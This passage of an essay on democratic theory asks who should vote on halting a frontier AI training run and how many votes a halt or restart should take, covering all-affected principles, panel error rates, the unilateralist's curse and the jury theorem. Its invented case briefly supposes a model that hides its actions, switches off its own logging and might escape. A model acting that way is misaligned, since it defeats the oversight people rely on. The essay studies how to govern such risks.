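Dahl thought the best general principle was that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Much of the principle's appeal comes from cases where people are left out. Before women could vote, parliaments passed laws that deeply affected them without giving them any say, and a state that builds a nuclear power station on its border puts its neighbours at risk without asking them. Complaints about AI often take this form. In February 2026, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* quoted the technology critic Tristan Harris's remark that six people are determining the future of eight billion without their consent. The columnist, Steven Boykey Sidley, wanted a public vote but admitted he had no idea what question to put on the ballot paper.

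The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision leads to a nearly global electorate. Limiting the vote to people the decision actually affects is circular, because who is affected depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. For example, people in Lagos may be harmed if a training run continues and the model escapes, but they may never notice if the run stops. Goodin's solution, as Song explains, was to include anyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible question on the ballot, which is virtually everyone in the world. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) accepted that an ideal democracy would set no limit on who votes, though he kept some limits on what they may vote on.

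Goodin's later essay on geography, in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), explains why local electorates once made sense. Neighbours used to deal with one another more often, more deeply, over more matters and with more certainty than with strangers. Distance was a fair proxy for these differences, but states and companies now do much that affects people far away. He suggests that distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide up responsibilities. A user in Kenya could then vote on halting frontier models without also voting on American schools.

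Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, tries to narrow the principle to include only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This would exclude many remote possibilities, but it may not shrink the electorate for a halt much. If the testers are right that the model can hide its actions, a careful official would foresee harm abroad.

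Miller's more fundamental objection is that having interests at stake usually entitles people to due consideration, which is less than a vote. A selection committee should weigh every candidate fairly, but the candidates should not sit on it. When firms bid for a government contract, their employees may have a lot of money at stake and still have no claim to help choose the winner. These comparisons fit the panel well when it must decide whether the model failed its test, because that calls for an impartial finding, but less well when it must decide how much danger to accept, since the people who would face the danger have a special claim to decide that.

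### Everyone subject to the decision

A narrower principle gives the vote to the people whom a decision binds. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) defends it by appealing to personal autonomy. Coercion subjects one person to another's will, so a state must justify its coercion to the people it coerces. He argues that, for a democrat, those people must have a real chance to take part, even if they could in principle accept the state's reasons. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, and he infers that foreigners are owed a say in them.

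A halt coerces a much smaller group. The state threatens the company, and perhaps its executives and engineers, with penalties if they carry on. It doesn't threaten users or the town's residents. Applying the principle separately to each decision would therefore make the developer almost the entire electorate for its own halt.

Defenders of the principle can avoid this result by applying it to a whole system of law. Dahl's later version (1989) includes all adults subject to an association's binding decisions, and Miller emphasises that living under a large body of enforced laws shapes a person's life. On this reading, the developer's engineers would vote alongside everyone else who lives under the same laws. That includes an engineer from India on a work visa, who would be excluded if only citizens could vote.

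It is harder to say whether foreign companies are entitled to take part. The United States might, for example, threaten to prosecute anyone, anywhere, who trained a model above a certain level. Miller's first reply to Abizadeh, *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), distinguishes coercion from prevention and holds that prevention need not undermine autonomy or give anyone a democratic entitlement. A ban on large training runs prevents one activity and leaves a company free to do almost anything else, so on this view a foreign developer would have no claim to a vote.

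Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, answers by varying one of Miller's examples. He agrees with Miller that Jane does not coerce Peter by telling him she will not join him if he goes to a particular Thai restaurant. But if she credibly threatens to kill or imprison him for going there, she does coerce him, even though he can still eat anywhere else. Abizadeh adds that a law against murder is also purely preventive, so Miller's distinction would exempt much of the criminal law from the need for democratic justification.

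Abizadeh seems right that a ban backed by prison is coercive, but it is less clear that the remedy is to let foreign engineers vote in the United States. Miller has more recently suggested that states should generally stop making laws that apply to people abroad, except where self-defence requires it, and make reciprocal arrangements with other states instead. For frontier AI, this would mean that each government halts the developers in its own territory under a common agreement.

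### Existing citizens

Song and Miller both defend the electorates that states already have because of what democracy needs in order to work, though neither thinks that existing borders are sacred. In any single vote, the majority usually gets its way and the minority has no influence on the result, but over many votes on different subjects, most people can expect to win fairly often, provided that the same majority does not win every time. If an electorate is assembled only to decide on a single halt, the losers have no later votes in which they might win.

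People who expect to go on living together also have a reason to obey decisions they dislike, because they want others to do the same. Their representatives know whom they must answer to. If each decision had its own electorate, Song expects that people would argue mostly about who should vote rather than about the issue. The developer's run has two months left, and a dispute over the electorate could easily outlast it.

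This is a strong case for using an existing electorate when time is short. It does little to include people outside the country, who would face the same danger but have no vote. Song would use the other two principles to adjust the electorate, for instance by admitting resident non-citizens where this is consistent with political equality. Miller accepts that rules negotiated between states can be legitimate even if voters don't control them directly.

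### One halt, four electorates

The same question, whether to stop this run, could go to any of the following groups.

| Electorate | Best reason for choosing it | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| The town beside the data centre | Its residents live with the building and may depend on it for work | Nearly everyone the model could help or harm |
| The voters of California | The company has its headquarters under their laws | The town, and the rest of the country |
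| The national electorate | They live under the same national laws as the company and will vote together again | Users abroad, and foreigners in danger |
| All of humanity | A model that escaped could harm anyone | People not yet born |

California is not the right electorate under any of the three principles. Its voters are a small fraction of the people affected and have no special exposure to this model. The case for letting them decide rests on their state's legal authority over a company based there. That authority is a good reason to think their vote could take effect, but a weaker reason to think they should decide for everyone else. The town has a strong claim on matters such as water and noise, which local votes on data centres can address.

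Users abroad would lose little from this halt, because stopping a training run leaves existing models in operation. A halt that also shut down those models would affect users at once, as the June order against Anthropic affected foreign nationals. Even then, nobody would be threatening the users themselves, so they would have a claim under the affected principle but probably not under the other. According to Song, Miller has suggested that foreigners whom a state may coerce could send representatives to address its legislature before it decides. That arrangement would also suit users abroad.

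Patients have much more to lose. Suppose the finished model would help researchers find a treatment a year earlier. If development were halted, some people would die waiting for the treatment, but nobody can say in advance who they are, so an electorate limited to known victims would exclude them. Goodin's global electorate includes them. Under the subjection principle, they get no vote on account of their illness, because the halt does not order them to do anything, though they each have one vote as citizens. Miller's distinction seems to work best here, since a panel can take the deaths from delay into account without seating the patients. The panel also has to count the deaths that the model might cause.

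Future people cannot vote, but others could vote for them. Gustaf Arrhenius, in a paper that Bowman (2022) includes in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, considers "guardian angels", representatives who would vote in future people's interests. He finds that some versions of the affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare. If future people greatly outnumber the living, their guardians would decide every vote on a halt. It is hard to predict how they would vote, because future people need humanity to survive but would also benefit from earlier cures.

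Tännsjö denies in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that we can affect people who live several generations from now. A familiar argument for this kind of view is that large choices change who is born, so no particular future person ends up worse off. If he is right, the affected principle does not require guardians for distant generations. The subjection principle gives future people no claim over a four-month halt that ends before they are born. It would give them a claim over a permanent ban, but they could exercise that claim themselves by repealing the ban, if its terms allowed repeal.

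### Whether developers should vote

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a worldwide halt to the race for superhuman AI. An essay on the book's website, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, argues that something has gone wrong if AI companies get a vote on what happens next. It calls most of their executives too unreliable to make deals with. It adds that a chief executive who tried to stop might be replaced, and that if one company shut down, another would carry on. Governments need experts in making chips, building data centres and monitoring foreign compliance, but the essay argues that skill at making models more capable does not qualify anyone to decide whether that work should stop.

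The essay's test is whether a plan would fail if Sam Altman or the head of Google said no. This is a good test for a veto, but it does not rule out an ordinary vote, because a developer with one vote in five can say no and lose. The argument against giving developers even an ordinary vote has to rest on their conflict of interest, and Miller's example of job candidates supports that argument.

A developer may know the model best, but that does not entitle it to a vote. The panel in the invented case needs the engineers to help it judge whether they can correct the fault while training continues. It can question them and demand their records without letting them vote, just as a court hears expert witnesses who do not join the jury. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further and advises officials who are convinced of the danger to give the heads of AI companies no sway and to consult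 independent researchers, but that advice is hard to follow when only the company has seen the evidence.

The developer is also subject to the order, which gives it a better argument, because the subjection principle exists to protect people in that position. Its staff already have some protection as voters in the country where they live. Whether the company itself should have a vote is less clear. In another paper in Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue that both main principles tacitly require a voter to be capable of acting and to be sentient or conscious. A company can act, but it is not conscious. They also note that democratic associations can have corporations as members. A consortium of developers would be such an association, so a company may have a stronger claim to vote in a body it has joined than in one that represents the public. Being subject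 to the order does entitle the company to a hearing before the decision and a way to challenge it afterwards.

Finally, the developer has to carry out the order. Its engineers know how to save the unfinished model and shut down the run safely, and they may cooperate more willingly if consulted. That is a sensible reason to ask them how to stop, but giving them a vote on whether to stop for the same reason would reward the companies most able to obstruct a halt.

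Arrhenius observes that discussions of the affected principle often overlook how many forms influence can take. People may have a vote, a veto, or only the right to join the deliberation or make proposals. On the panel of five, a vote can be much weaker than a veto. Suppose the rival's employee always votes for a halt and the developer's nominee always votes against. If a halt needs three votes, two of the other three members must support it, and that would still be true if the nominee lost the vote and the threshold stayed at three. The nominee's vote therefore makes no difference, although the nominee may still persuade another member during deliberation. If a halt needs all five votes, the nominee can block any halt.

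### Finding and weighting the stakeholders

Leaving the developer out still leaves the question of whom to include. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, approach it through social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into one decision. They model an AI system as a function:

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

Here *X* is the input to the system, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the stated preferences of *n* stakeholders, and *Y* is the output. The company that controls the system is not one of the *n*, because it already chooses *f*. This is a modelling assumption and not an argument about rights, but the same reasoning also applies to a halt, because the developer has already influenced the outcome by designing the model and choosing its safeguards.

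Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the public at large, and they argue that the first collective decision should be whether to build a system at all. They leave open how to identify the stakeholders at each stage and how much each should count. Voting theory usually starts from anonymity, the requirement that a rule ignore who cast which vote. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity suits AI, since a system may affect some people far more than others. Anonymity is also too easy to satisfy, because a system that ignored everybody would treat them all alike.

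Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss several ways to weight votes. One makes a person's vote proportional to how much the decision affects them relative to others. Another, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among many decisions as they choose. A patient could use less of it on parking and more on the halt, and no official would have to measure anyone's stake. But this method requires a series of votes, so it wouldn't work for a body that meets only to decide a single halt.

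A vote on a single halt could use proportional weights, but these depend on the facts in dispute. Suppose 900 voters with a stake of 1 each want the run to stop, and 100 patients with a stake of 10 each want it to continue. With equal votes, the run stops by 900 to 100. With weighted votes, it continues by 1,000 to 900. But if the model is more dangerous than the organisers assumed, and each of the 900 has a stake of 2, the run stops by 1,800 to at most 1,000. Bachmann and colleagues want such weights to be set democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers. To set them, the council would first have to estimate how dangerous the run is, which is much of what the voters were supposed to decide.

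## How many votes it takes to stop and to restart

Choosing a decision rule, like weighting votes by each voter's stake, requires an estimate of how dangerous the run is. The panel of five could require a simple majority of three votes for a halt, a supermajority of four, or all five. It could also let any one member stop the run. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where mission control asks every station in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket.

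Letting one vote halt the run is the same rule as requiring all five members to agree before it continues. "Unanimity" is therefore an incomplete description of a rule unless it is clear whether the run halts or continues when the members disagree.

### Majority rule and the default

The mathematician Kenneth May gave majority rule its best-known formal defence in 1952. He proved that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out:

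- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats all voters alike (anonymity).
- It treats both options alike, so that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too (neutrality).
- Extra votes for an option never count against it, and one extra vote breaks a tie (positive responsiveness).

A rule that lets two members of five halt the run breaks the neutrality condition. If two vote to halt and three to continue, the run stops. If all five then switch sides, three vote to halt and the run still stops. Requiring four votes for a halt also breaks the condition, because it favors continuing.

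Neutrality is attractive when nobody can say in advance which mistake would be worse. Criminal courts reject it and presume the accused innocent, and the developer would like a similar default for its training run. The testers might argue for the opposite default by comparing the model to a new medicine, which a company must show to be safe before selling it.

Whom a high threshold protects depends on what happens when a vote falls short of it. Suppose the official, the scientist and the rival's employee want to stop the run, and the other two members want it to continue. If a halt takes four of the five votes, the run continues, so the rule protects the developer from the panel. If continuing takes four votes, the same split stops the run, so the rule protects everyone else from the developer.

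### Being bound and failing to decide

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock divided the costs of any activity into two kinds. External costs are those a person suffers because of what others do, including group decisions that go against them. Decision-making costs are those of taking part, such as the time and effort spent reaching agreement. They also counted the lost value of bargains that nobody manages to make.

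Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* relates both costs to the number of people who must agree. As that number rises, a member is less likely to lose a vote, and under unanimity the group cannot bind anyone against their will. But decision-making costs also rise, steeply so near unanimity. If a halt takes three votes and one member asks too much for theirs, the others can look for a different third vote. If it takes all five, the developer's nominee could refuse to agree unless every rival stops as well. The best rule has the lowest total of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why that should usually be a bare majority, and remarked that 51 per cent did not seem much better than 49.

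Buchanan and Tullock also thought that people would want near-unanimity before a group could restrict established property rights, because a hostile decision could cost an owner so much. The developer could fairly cite this in its favour. However, unanimity removes only the external costs that the group itself imposes. In their example, smoke from a factory soils the neighbours' laundry, and the neighbours gain nothing from a rule that lets the factory's owner block every remedy. Similarly, requiring five votes for a halt protects a member of the public against the panel's decisions but not against harm from the model.

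The argument also assumes that people choose the rule before they know which side of later disputes they will be on. That could be roughly true of a standing panel's founders, but the five members here already know whose run is at stake.

A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, points out that if all that matters is the time and effort of reaching a decision, the best rule is to let one person decide everything. Letting *any* one of five people order a halt is different, because the developer then has to worry about five people's mistakes instead of a single named official's.

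### Error rates for a panel of five

Suppose each of the five members detects a real danger 70 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. They judge independently and vote to halt whenever they think they have found a danger. If one vote is enough to halt a run, a safe run continues only when no member raises a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The panel therefore halts 41 per cent of safe runs. It misses a real danger only when all five members miss it, with a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent.

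| Votes needed to halt | Safe runs halted | Real dangers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 17% |

Requiring two votes to halt instead of one avoids about four fifths of the false halts, and the panel misses only three more dangers in every hundred. Raising the requirement from three votes to four prevents very few false halts, because few remain, and the panel then misses almost half of the real dangers. If the vote must be unanimous, the panel catches fewer dangers than any one member would alone.

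These error rates are invented, and a real panel would struggle to measure its own. It could ask members to judge models with planted faults, but these may be easier to find than real ones.

### Choosing a threshold

The table does not say which row is best, because that depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *C* be the cost of halting a safe run, *L* the loss from letting a dangerous one continue, and *p* the probability that the run is dangerous. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and continuing has an expected cost of *pL*. A halt is therefore the better choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

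*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The votes help to estimate *p*. A member is seven times as likely to vote for a halt if the danger is real (70 per cent against 10), and a third as likely to vote against one (30 per cent against 90). If *k* of the five members vote for a halt, then:

odds of danger = prior odds × 7ᵏ × (1/3)⁵⁻ᵏ

If 5 per cent of the runs the panel reviews are dangerous, the prior odds that a run is dangerous are 1 to 19.

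| Votes for a halt | Probability of danger | A halt is worthwhile if *L* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | about 4,600 × *C* |
| 1 | 0.5% | 220 × *C* |
| 2 | 9% | 10.5 × *C* |
| 3 | 67% | 0.5 × *C* |

If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless halt, the panel should stop the run on one vote. The panel should require two votes if a missed danger is 20 times as bad, and three if the two mistakes are equally bad. A simple majority is the right threshold for this panel only when a missed danger is between half and about ten times as bad as a needless halt.

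This matches a general result about committees that accept or reject projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, proved that a simple majority is best when members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one and a random project would break even on average. Fewer votes are better when members are more likely to reject a good project than to approve a bad one and a random project would make a profit on average. Both conditions for fewer votes hold if the project is a halt and *L* is 20 times *C*. The members miss 30 per cent of dangers but raise false alarms 10 per cent of the time, and a random halt would do slightly more good than harm on average.

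Sah and Stiglitz also found that a larger committee should have a higher threshold, but that the threshold should rise by less than the number of members added. If the panel grew to nine members with the same error rates, and *L* were still 20 times *C*, the best threshold would be four. The panel would then halt 0.8 per cent of safe runs, down from 8.1 per cent under the two-of-five rule, and catch slightly more of the dangerous ones. The extra members would cost money and might slow the panel's decision, which matters when the run has only two months left.

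The hardest part is agreeing on *L*. Someone who thinks the model might kill a large share of humanity may put *L* at millions of times *C*. Above about 4,600 times *C*, the run should stop under the formula even if nobody on the panel votes for a halt, so the vote would be pointless. The developer would conclude that the estimate is absurd and the other side that such runs should not start, and no way of counting votes can settle that disagreement. The prior has a smaller effect. If only 1 per cent of runs were dangerous, the threshold at 20 times *C* would rise from two votes to three.

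For numerical thresholds of this kind, Bachmann and colleagues suggest procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme or strategic answers. If the members put *L* at 1,000, 100, 20, 20 and 1 times *C*, the median is 20 and a halt takes two votes. The nominee, who said 1, could have said 0 without changing the result.

### Shared information and strategic voting

The calculations hold only if the members' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same test report, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the panel would catch 70 per cent of dangers and halt 10 per cent of safe runs whatever threshold it used. Five votes for a halt would then mean a 27 per cent probability of danger, compared with 99.9 per cent if the members' errors were independent.

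Partial overlap in the evidence can be just as misleading. If three members rely on one report and vote for a halt, while two others investigate separately and find nothing, the probability of danger is about 4 per cent, which is lower than before the vote even though a majority voted to stop. The older mechanisms that Rosenbacke and colleagues collect include a Talmudic rule that an accused person went free if every judge voted guilty, because a court in which no judge found anything to say for the accused had stopped looking for a defence.

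Mission control's rule makes more sense because each station watches a different part of the rocket, so the other stations' silence is no evidence against a fault that one station has found. A panel could copy this by making one member responsible for security, another for the model's behaviour and so on. A single veto would then be easier to defend than on a panel where five people answer the same question.

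Members still have good reason to talk. Sah and Stiglitz assume that each member reports only a yes or a no, so a member who is nearly certain counts for no more than one who is barely persuaded. If all five could pool everything they knew and agreed about the costs, they would reach the same conclusion and the threshold would hardly matter. It matters because members run out of time, keep secrets or still disagree after hearing everything.

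Members may also vote strategically even when they all want the right outcome. Suppose a halt takes all five votes and the scientist sees no danger. Her vote matters only if the other four have voted to halt. If four members have found a danger, the probability that it is real is 98 per cent, so she should vote to halt despite her own judgement. If every member reasons this way, they will all vote to halt whatever they have seen, and the votes will carry no information. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this argument about juries in 1998, and concluded that requiring unanimity could lead juries to convict more innocent people.

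The reverse happens if one vote is enough for a halt. Suppose *L* is 20 times *C*. A member who finds a danger might reason that her vote matters only if nobody else has found one. The probability of danger would then be 0.5 per cent, well below the 4.8 per cent that would justify a halt, so she doesn't vote for one.

With a threshold of two, the best for those costs, the problem disappears. A member's vote changes the outcome only if exactly one other member has voted to halt. If she has also found a danger, the probability that it is real is 9 per cent, so she should vote to halt. If she has not, the probability is 0.5 per cent, so she should vote against. She therefore does best by voting honestly, provided the others do too.

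People vote strategically in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports tests on groups of three and six, some of which could deliberate before voting. Under a unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of a conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory fitted individual votes better than the groups' final decisions.

The theory also depends on whether jurors can talk to each other and whether a mistrial is possible. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds both and identifies conditions under which honest voting is stable again and unanimity does better than any other rule. A panel could create an equivalent of a mistrial by ordering new tests whenever it was not unanimous for either halting or continuing, but somebody would still have to decide whether to train the model in the meantime. Feddersen, quoted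 in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), doubts that requiring unanimity encourages discussion as much as people have supposed.

All of these models assume that members share a goal. If the rival's employee and the nominee instead vote in their companies' interests, a single-vote rule halts every run. Under a three-vote rule, the other three members decide, and they catch 78 per cent of real dangers and halt 2.8 per cent of safe runs.

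### The unilateralist's curse

Without a panel, each developer decides for itself whether to start a dangerous run. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many bad projects even if every developer cares only about the common good. In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead, so the country with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone.

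In their model, a project has a true value *V*, and each of *N* agents estimates it with an independent random error. An agent goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one agent goes ahead is:

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the project is harmful, with *V* = −1, a single developer would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so is 58 per cent with five developers and 82 per cent with ten. The individual estimates are not biased towards going ahead, so hiring more public-spirited executives would not solve the problem.

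The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action, because the member with the most pessimistic estimate then decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling. Their main political example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but governments often defend them by appealing to the common good, as the United States did in 2011 when it blocked a resolution condemning Israeli settlements. A panel on which one vote stops a run has this problem, and its 41 per cent rate of false halts is calculated in the same way as the developers' 58 per cent. If a halt requires all five votes, the member least in favour of halting can block it.

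A rational agent would correct for the curse. Before going ahead, a developer should ask what the project is probably worth given that nobody else thought it worth starting. Under one set of assumptions in the paper, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and each of four only if its estimate is more than 1 standard deviation above zero. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that people who can each block a project should do the opposite and raise their estimate of its benefits.

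*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this reasoning further. If everyone stays silent because they expect the others to have good reasons for silence, silence is no longer evidence, and each agent should go back to trusting its own judgement. In the stable outcome, each agent who favours the project acts at random with a certain probability. That probability is about 15 per cent for a group of 15 agents who are each right 75 per cent of the time and want to go ahead if success is more likely than not. The group still makes many mistakes, and a majority vote would reduce them much faster. It also seems unlikely that a developer's board would decide at random whether to go ahead with a training run.

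Bostrom and colleagues likewise think that most people cannot do these calculations reliably and would do better to defer to a group decision. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because it would no longer matter how many others might act. A majority vote does better because it follows the middle estimate and ignores extreme ones. In 1974 a group of American biologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The suspension held until they met at Asilomar, California, the following February.

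A vote among everyone able to start a run would not be neutral, however, because it would leave out companies that could have built frontier models but decided that it was too dangerous and never acquired the means. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem in general terms, and also ask whether an agent that intends to ignore the result should have a vote. They leave both questions open.

People also disagree about how much the curse matters in practice. Armstrong points out that a chemist with a promising but possibly harmful drug should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the harm. He expects the curse to do the most damage where such checks are missing: with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. He names future AI as a case of all three. A developer could reply that tests before release serve the same purpose as drug trials. That is reasonable if the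 danger begins at release, but not if the model can do harm during training or testing.

Past mavericks are another reason for doubt. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that pressure to conform may once have offset the unilateralist's curse. There is little sign of such pressure among companies racing to build the next model.

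### Votes to restart

Suppose the panel has halted a run, and the developer says it has fixed the fault and asks to resume. The threshold for halting implies how many votes a restart should take. If two worried members are enough to stop a run, two should be enough to keep it stopped, so a restart takes four votes out of five. In general, if *k* of *n* votes can halt a run, a restart should take *n* − *k* + 1. If halting takes three votes out of five, so does restarting. If one vote can halt, a restart takes all five, and a single stubborn member can keep a safe run stopped indefinitely.

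Requiring the same number of votes to halt a run and to restart it is even-handed only if that number is three of five. If two votes are enough for either decision, two members can stop the run and the other three can restart it the same day. If both decisions take four votes, the run tends to stay in whichever state it is in. A run that three members want to stop continues, and a run halted by four votes to one stays halted until three of the four change their minds.

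A restart threshold above the matching one favours those who want the run stopped. If it takes three votes to halt and four to restart, two members can prolong a halt that they could not have started. One argument for the higher threshold is that the developer can apply repeatedly. Suppose the fault remains and the members judge afresh at each hearing, with the same error rates as before. The chance that they wrongly allow a restart within four hearings is then 51 per cent if a restart takes three votes and 12 per cent if it takes four. Members who have seen the same evidence before will probably repeat their earlier votes, so the real difference may be smaller. Limiting how often the developer may apply without new evidence would address the same problem more directly.

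The other option is for the halt to expire unless the panel renews it. On a panel of five where everyone votes, requiring three votes to renew a halt has the same effect as requiring three votes to end it. The results can differ when a member is absent or the panel does not meet. If one member is ill and the others split two against two, an expiring halt lapses and an open-ended one continues. Expiry therefore favours the developer, which can also gain by being slow to hand over the records the panel needs. The founders could prevent this by pausing the expiry period until the records arrive.

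One advantage of expiry is that it forces a second decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues defend clauses that make a law lapse unless someone renews it, on the ground that reopening a decision should not feel like admitting a mistake. Expiry also makes sense because the harm from a halt changes over time. A short halt does fairly little harm, since the developer has a saved copy of the model, but after several months the developer may have lost customers, staff and its lead. If *L* falls from 20 times *C* to 5 times *C* as a result, the best threshold rises from two votes to three. The panel could therefore let two members stop a run for thirty days and require three to extend the halt. The case for requiring a third vote is weaker if the delay has also revealed that the fault is worse than anyone thought, because *L* will have risen too.

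Restarting may require a vote even when a published test sets the condition for resuming the run. Bachmann and colleagues want people to agree on such standards before development begins, but they note that it may be unclear whether a finished system has met them, so a further collective decision may be necessary. In the panel's case, the developer might have trained the model on the same programming task in which it switched off its logging. Passing that task would then be poor evidence that the model no longer hides its actions elsewhere, and the members would have to vote on whether to trust the result.

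## Whether collective judgement about AI risk deserves to be followed

The five members may be wrong whether or not they vote to trust the developer's repair, so anyone who disagrees with them can ask why people should follow the result. One answer, which philosophers call an epistemic defence, is that the group is more likely to be right than the person who wants to ignore it. Another is that voting treats people who disagree as equals, as Waldron and Christiano argue, and that this is a reason to accept the result even when it is mistaken.

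Whether a vote is good evidence or only a way of treating people as equals matters most to those on the losing side. Suppose 101 citizens vote 60 to 41 to halt a training run, and one of the developer's engineers is sure the majority is wrong. If the vote is good evidence, she should probably change her mind. Rousseau held a view like this about the general will, arguing that a citizen who was outvoted had been mistaken about it. If the vote only treats people as equals, she can keep believing the halt is a mistake and campaign to reverse it, but she should still stop the run.

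### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the epistemic defence a precise form in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability, *p*, of being right, judges independently of the others and votes for the option that seems correct. The probability that the majority is right is then:

*P* = Σ (*n* choose *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

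As the group grows, this probability rises towards certainty if *p* is above one half and falls towards zero if *p* is below one half.

| Voters | Majority right if each is right 55% of the time | If each is right 51% of the time | If each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63% | 53% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 58% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 74% | 0.1% |

The theorem therefore counts against following a slightly misinformed electorate as strongly as it supports following a slightly informed one, and it does not show which kind a country has.

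It also implies that the engineer should take the 60 to 41 vote very seriously. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time and nothing else favours either answer, the majority has about a 98 per cent chance of being right. By the same arithmetic, a national vote of 50.1 per cent to 49.9 would amount to proof. People rightly do not treat close elections that way, because millions of voters do not judge independently.

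Voters can talk to one another and still judge independently, but shared news sources weaken an electorate's judgement, much as a shared test report weakens the panel's. Suppose each of the 101 voters repeats one of five news outlets, with about twenty voters per outlet, and each outlet is right 55 per cent of the time. The majority is then right only 59 per cent of the time, because the vote combines five judgements rather than 101.

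Campaigns can do more damage by lowering *p*. If advertising misled one in ten of the voters who would otherwise have been right, *p* would fall from 55 per cent to 49.5, and a majority of 101 voters would be right only 46 per cent of the time. With 10,001 voters, the figure would be 16 per cent. An accurate campaign would raise *p*, so the effect depends on whether the advertisements are true, which cannot be deduced from the theorem. American voters saw many of these advertisements in 2026. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid messages about holding the industry to account. According to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million, and those that favour stricter rules spent the larger share.

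Collective judgement is also hard to assess when the risk is new. Doctors who misread scans can find out later and improve, but there is no record of past votes on AI catastrophes to show how often the public was right. If a vote stops a training run, nobody may ever learn whether the run was dangerous. Ter-Minassian (2025) notes in *Democratizing AI Governance* that exaggerated threats and unrealistic optimism both distort public discussion of AI. Either could lead many voters to make the same mistake.

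The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether the model hides its actions. The question of whether to accept a 5 per cent chance of disaster in return for earlier medical treatments may not have one, and two voters who agree about every fact could still vote differently on it.

### Better than chance, and better for being varied

Estlund thinks the jury theorem is of little use in defending real democracies, since nobody can show that its conditions hold. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he defends them on the more modest ground that a procedure has authority if it does better than chance at reaching correct decisions, and if no other procedure that every reasonable point of view could accept would do better still. He compares this to a criminal trial, where people should generally respect the jury's verdict even when it has made an honest mistake,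 because trials tend to find the truth more reliably than a coin flip would. For Estlund, the engineer's expertise would not by itself entitle her to overrule the vote.

Estlund wants democracies to be good above all at avoiding disasters such as war, famine and epidemics, and a catastrophe caused by AI would belong on that list. But the evidence that democracies avoid disasters comes mostly from disasters that recur. The economist Amartya Sen found that functioning democracies with a free press do not have major famines, partly because voters punish governments that let people starve. Democracies cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that happens only once. Estlund could reply that authority belongs to the whole system, which does not have to earn it again on each new subject. That reply works better for an established legislature than for a new panel with no record.

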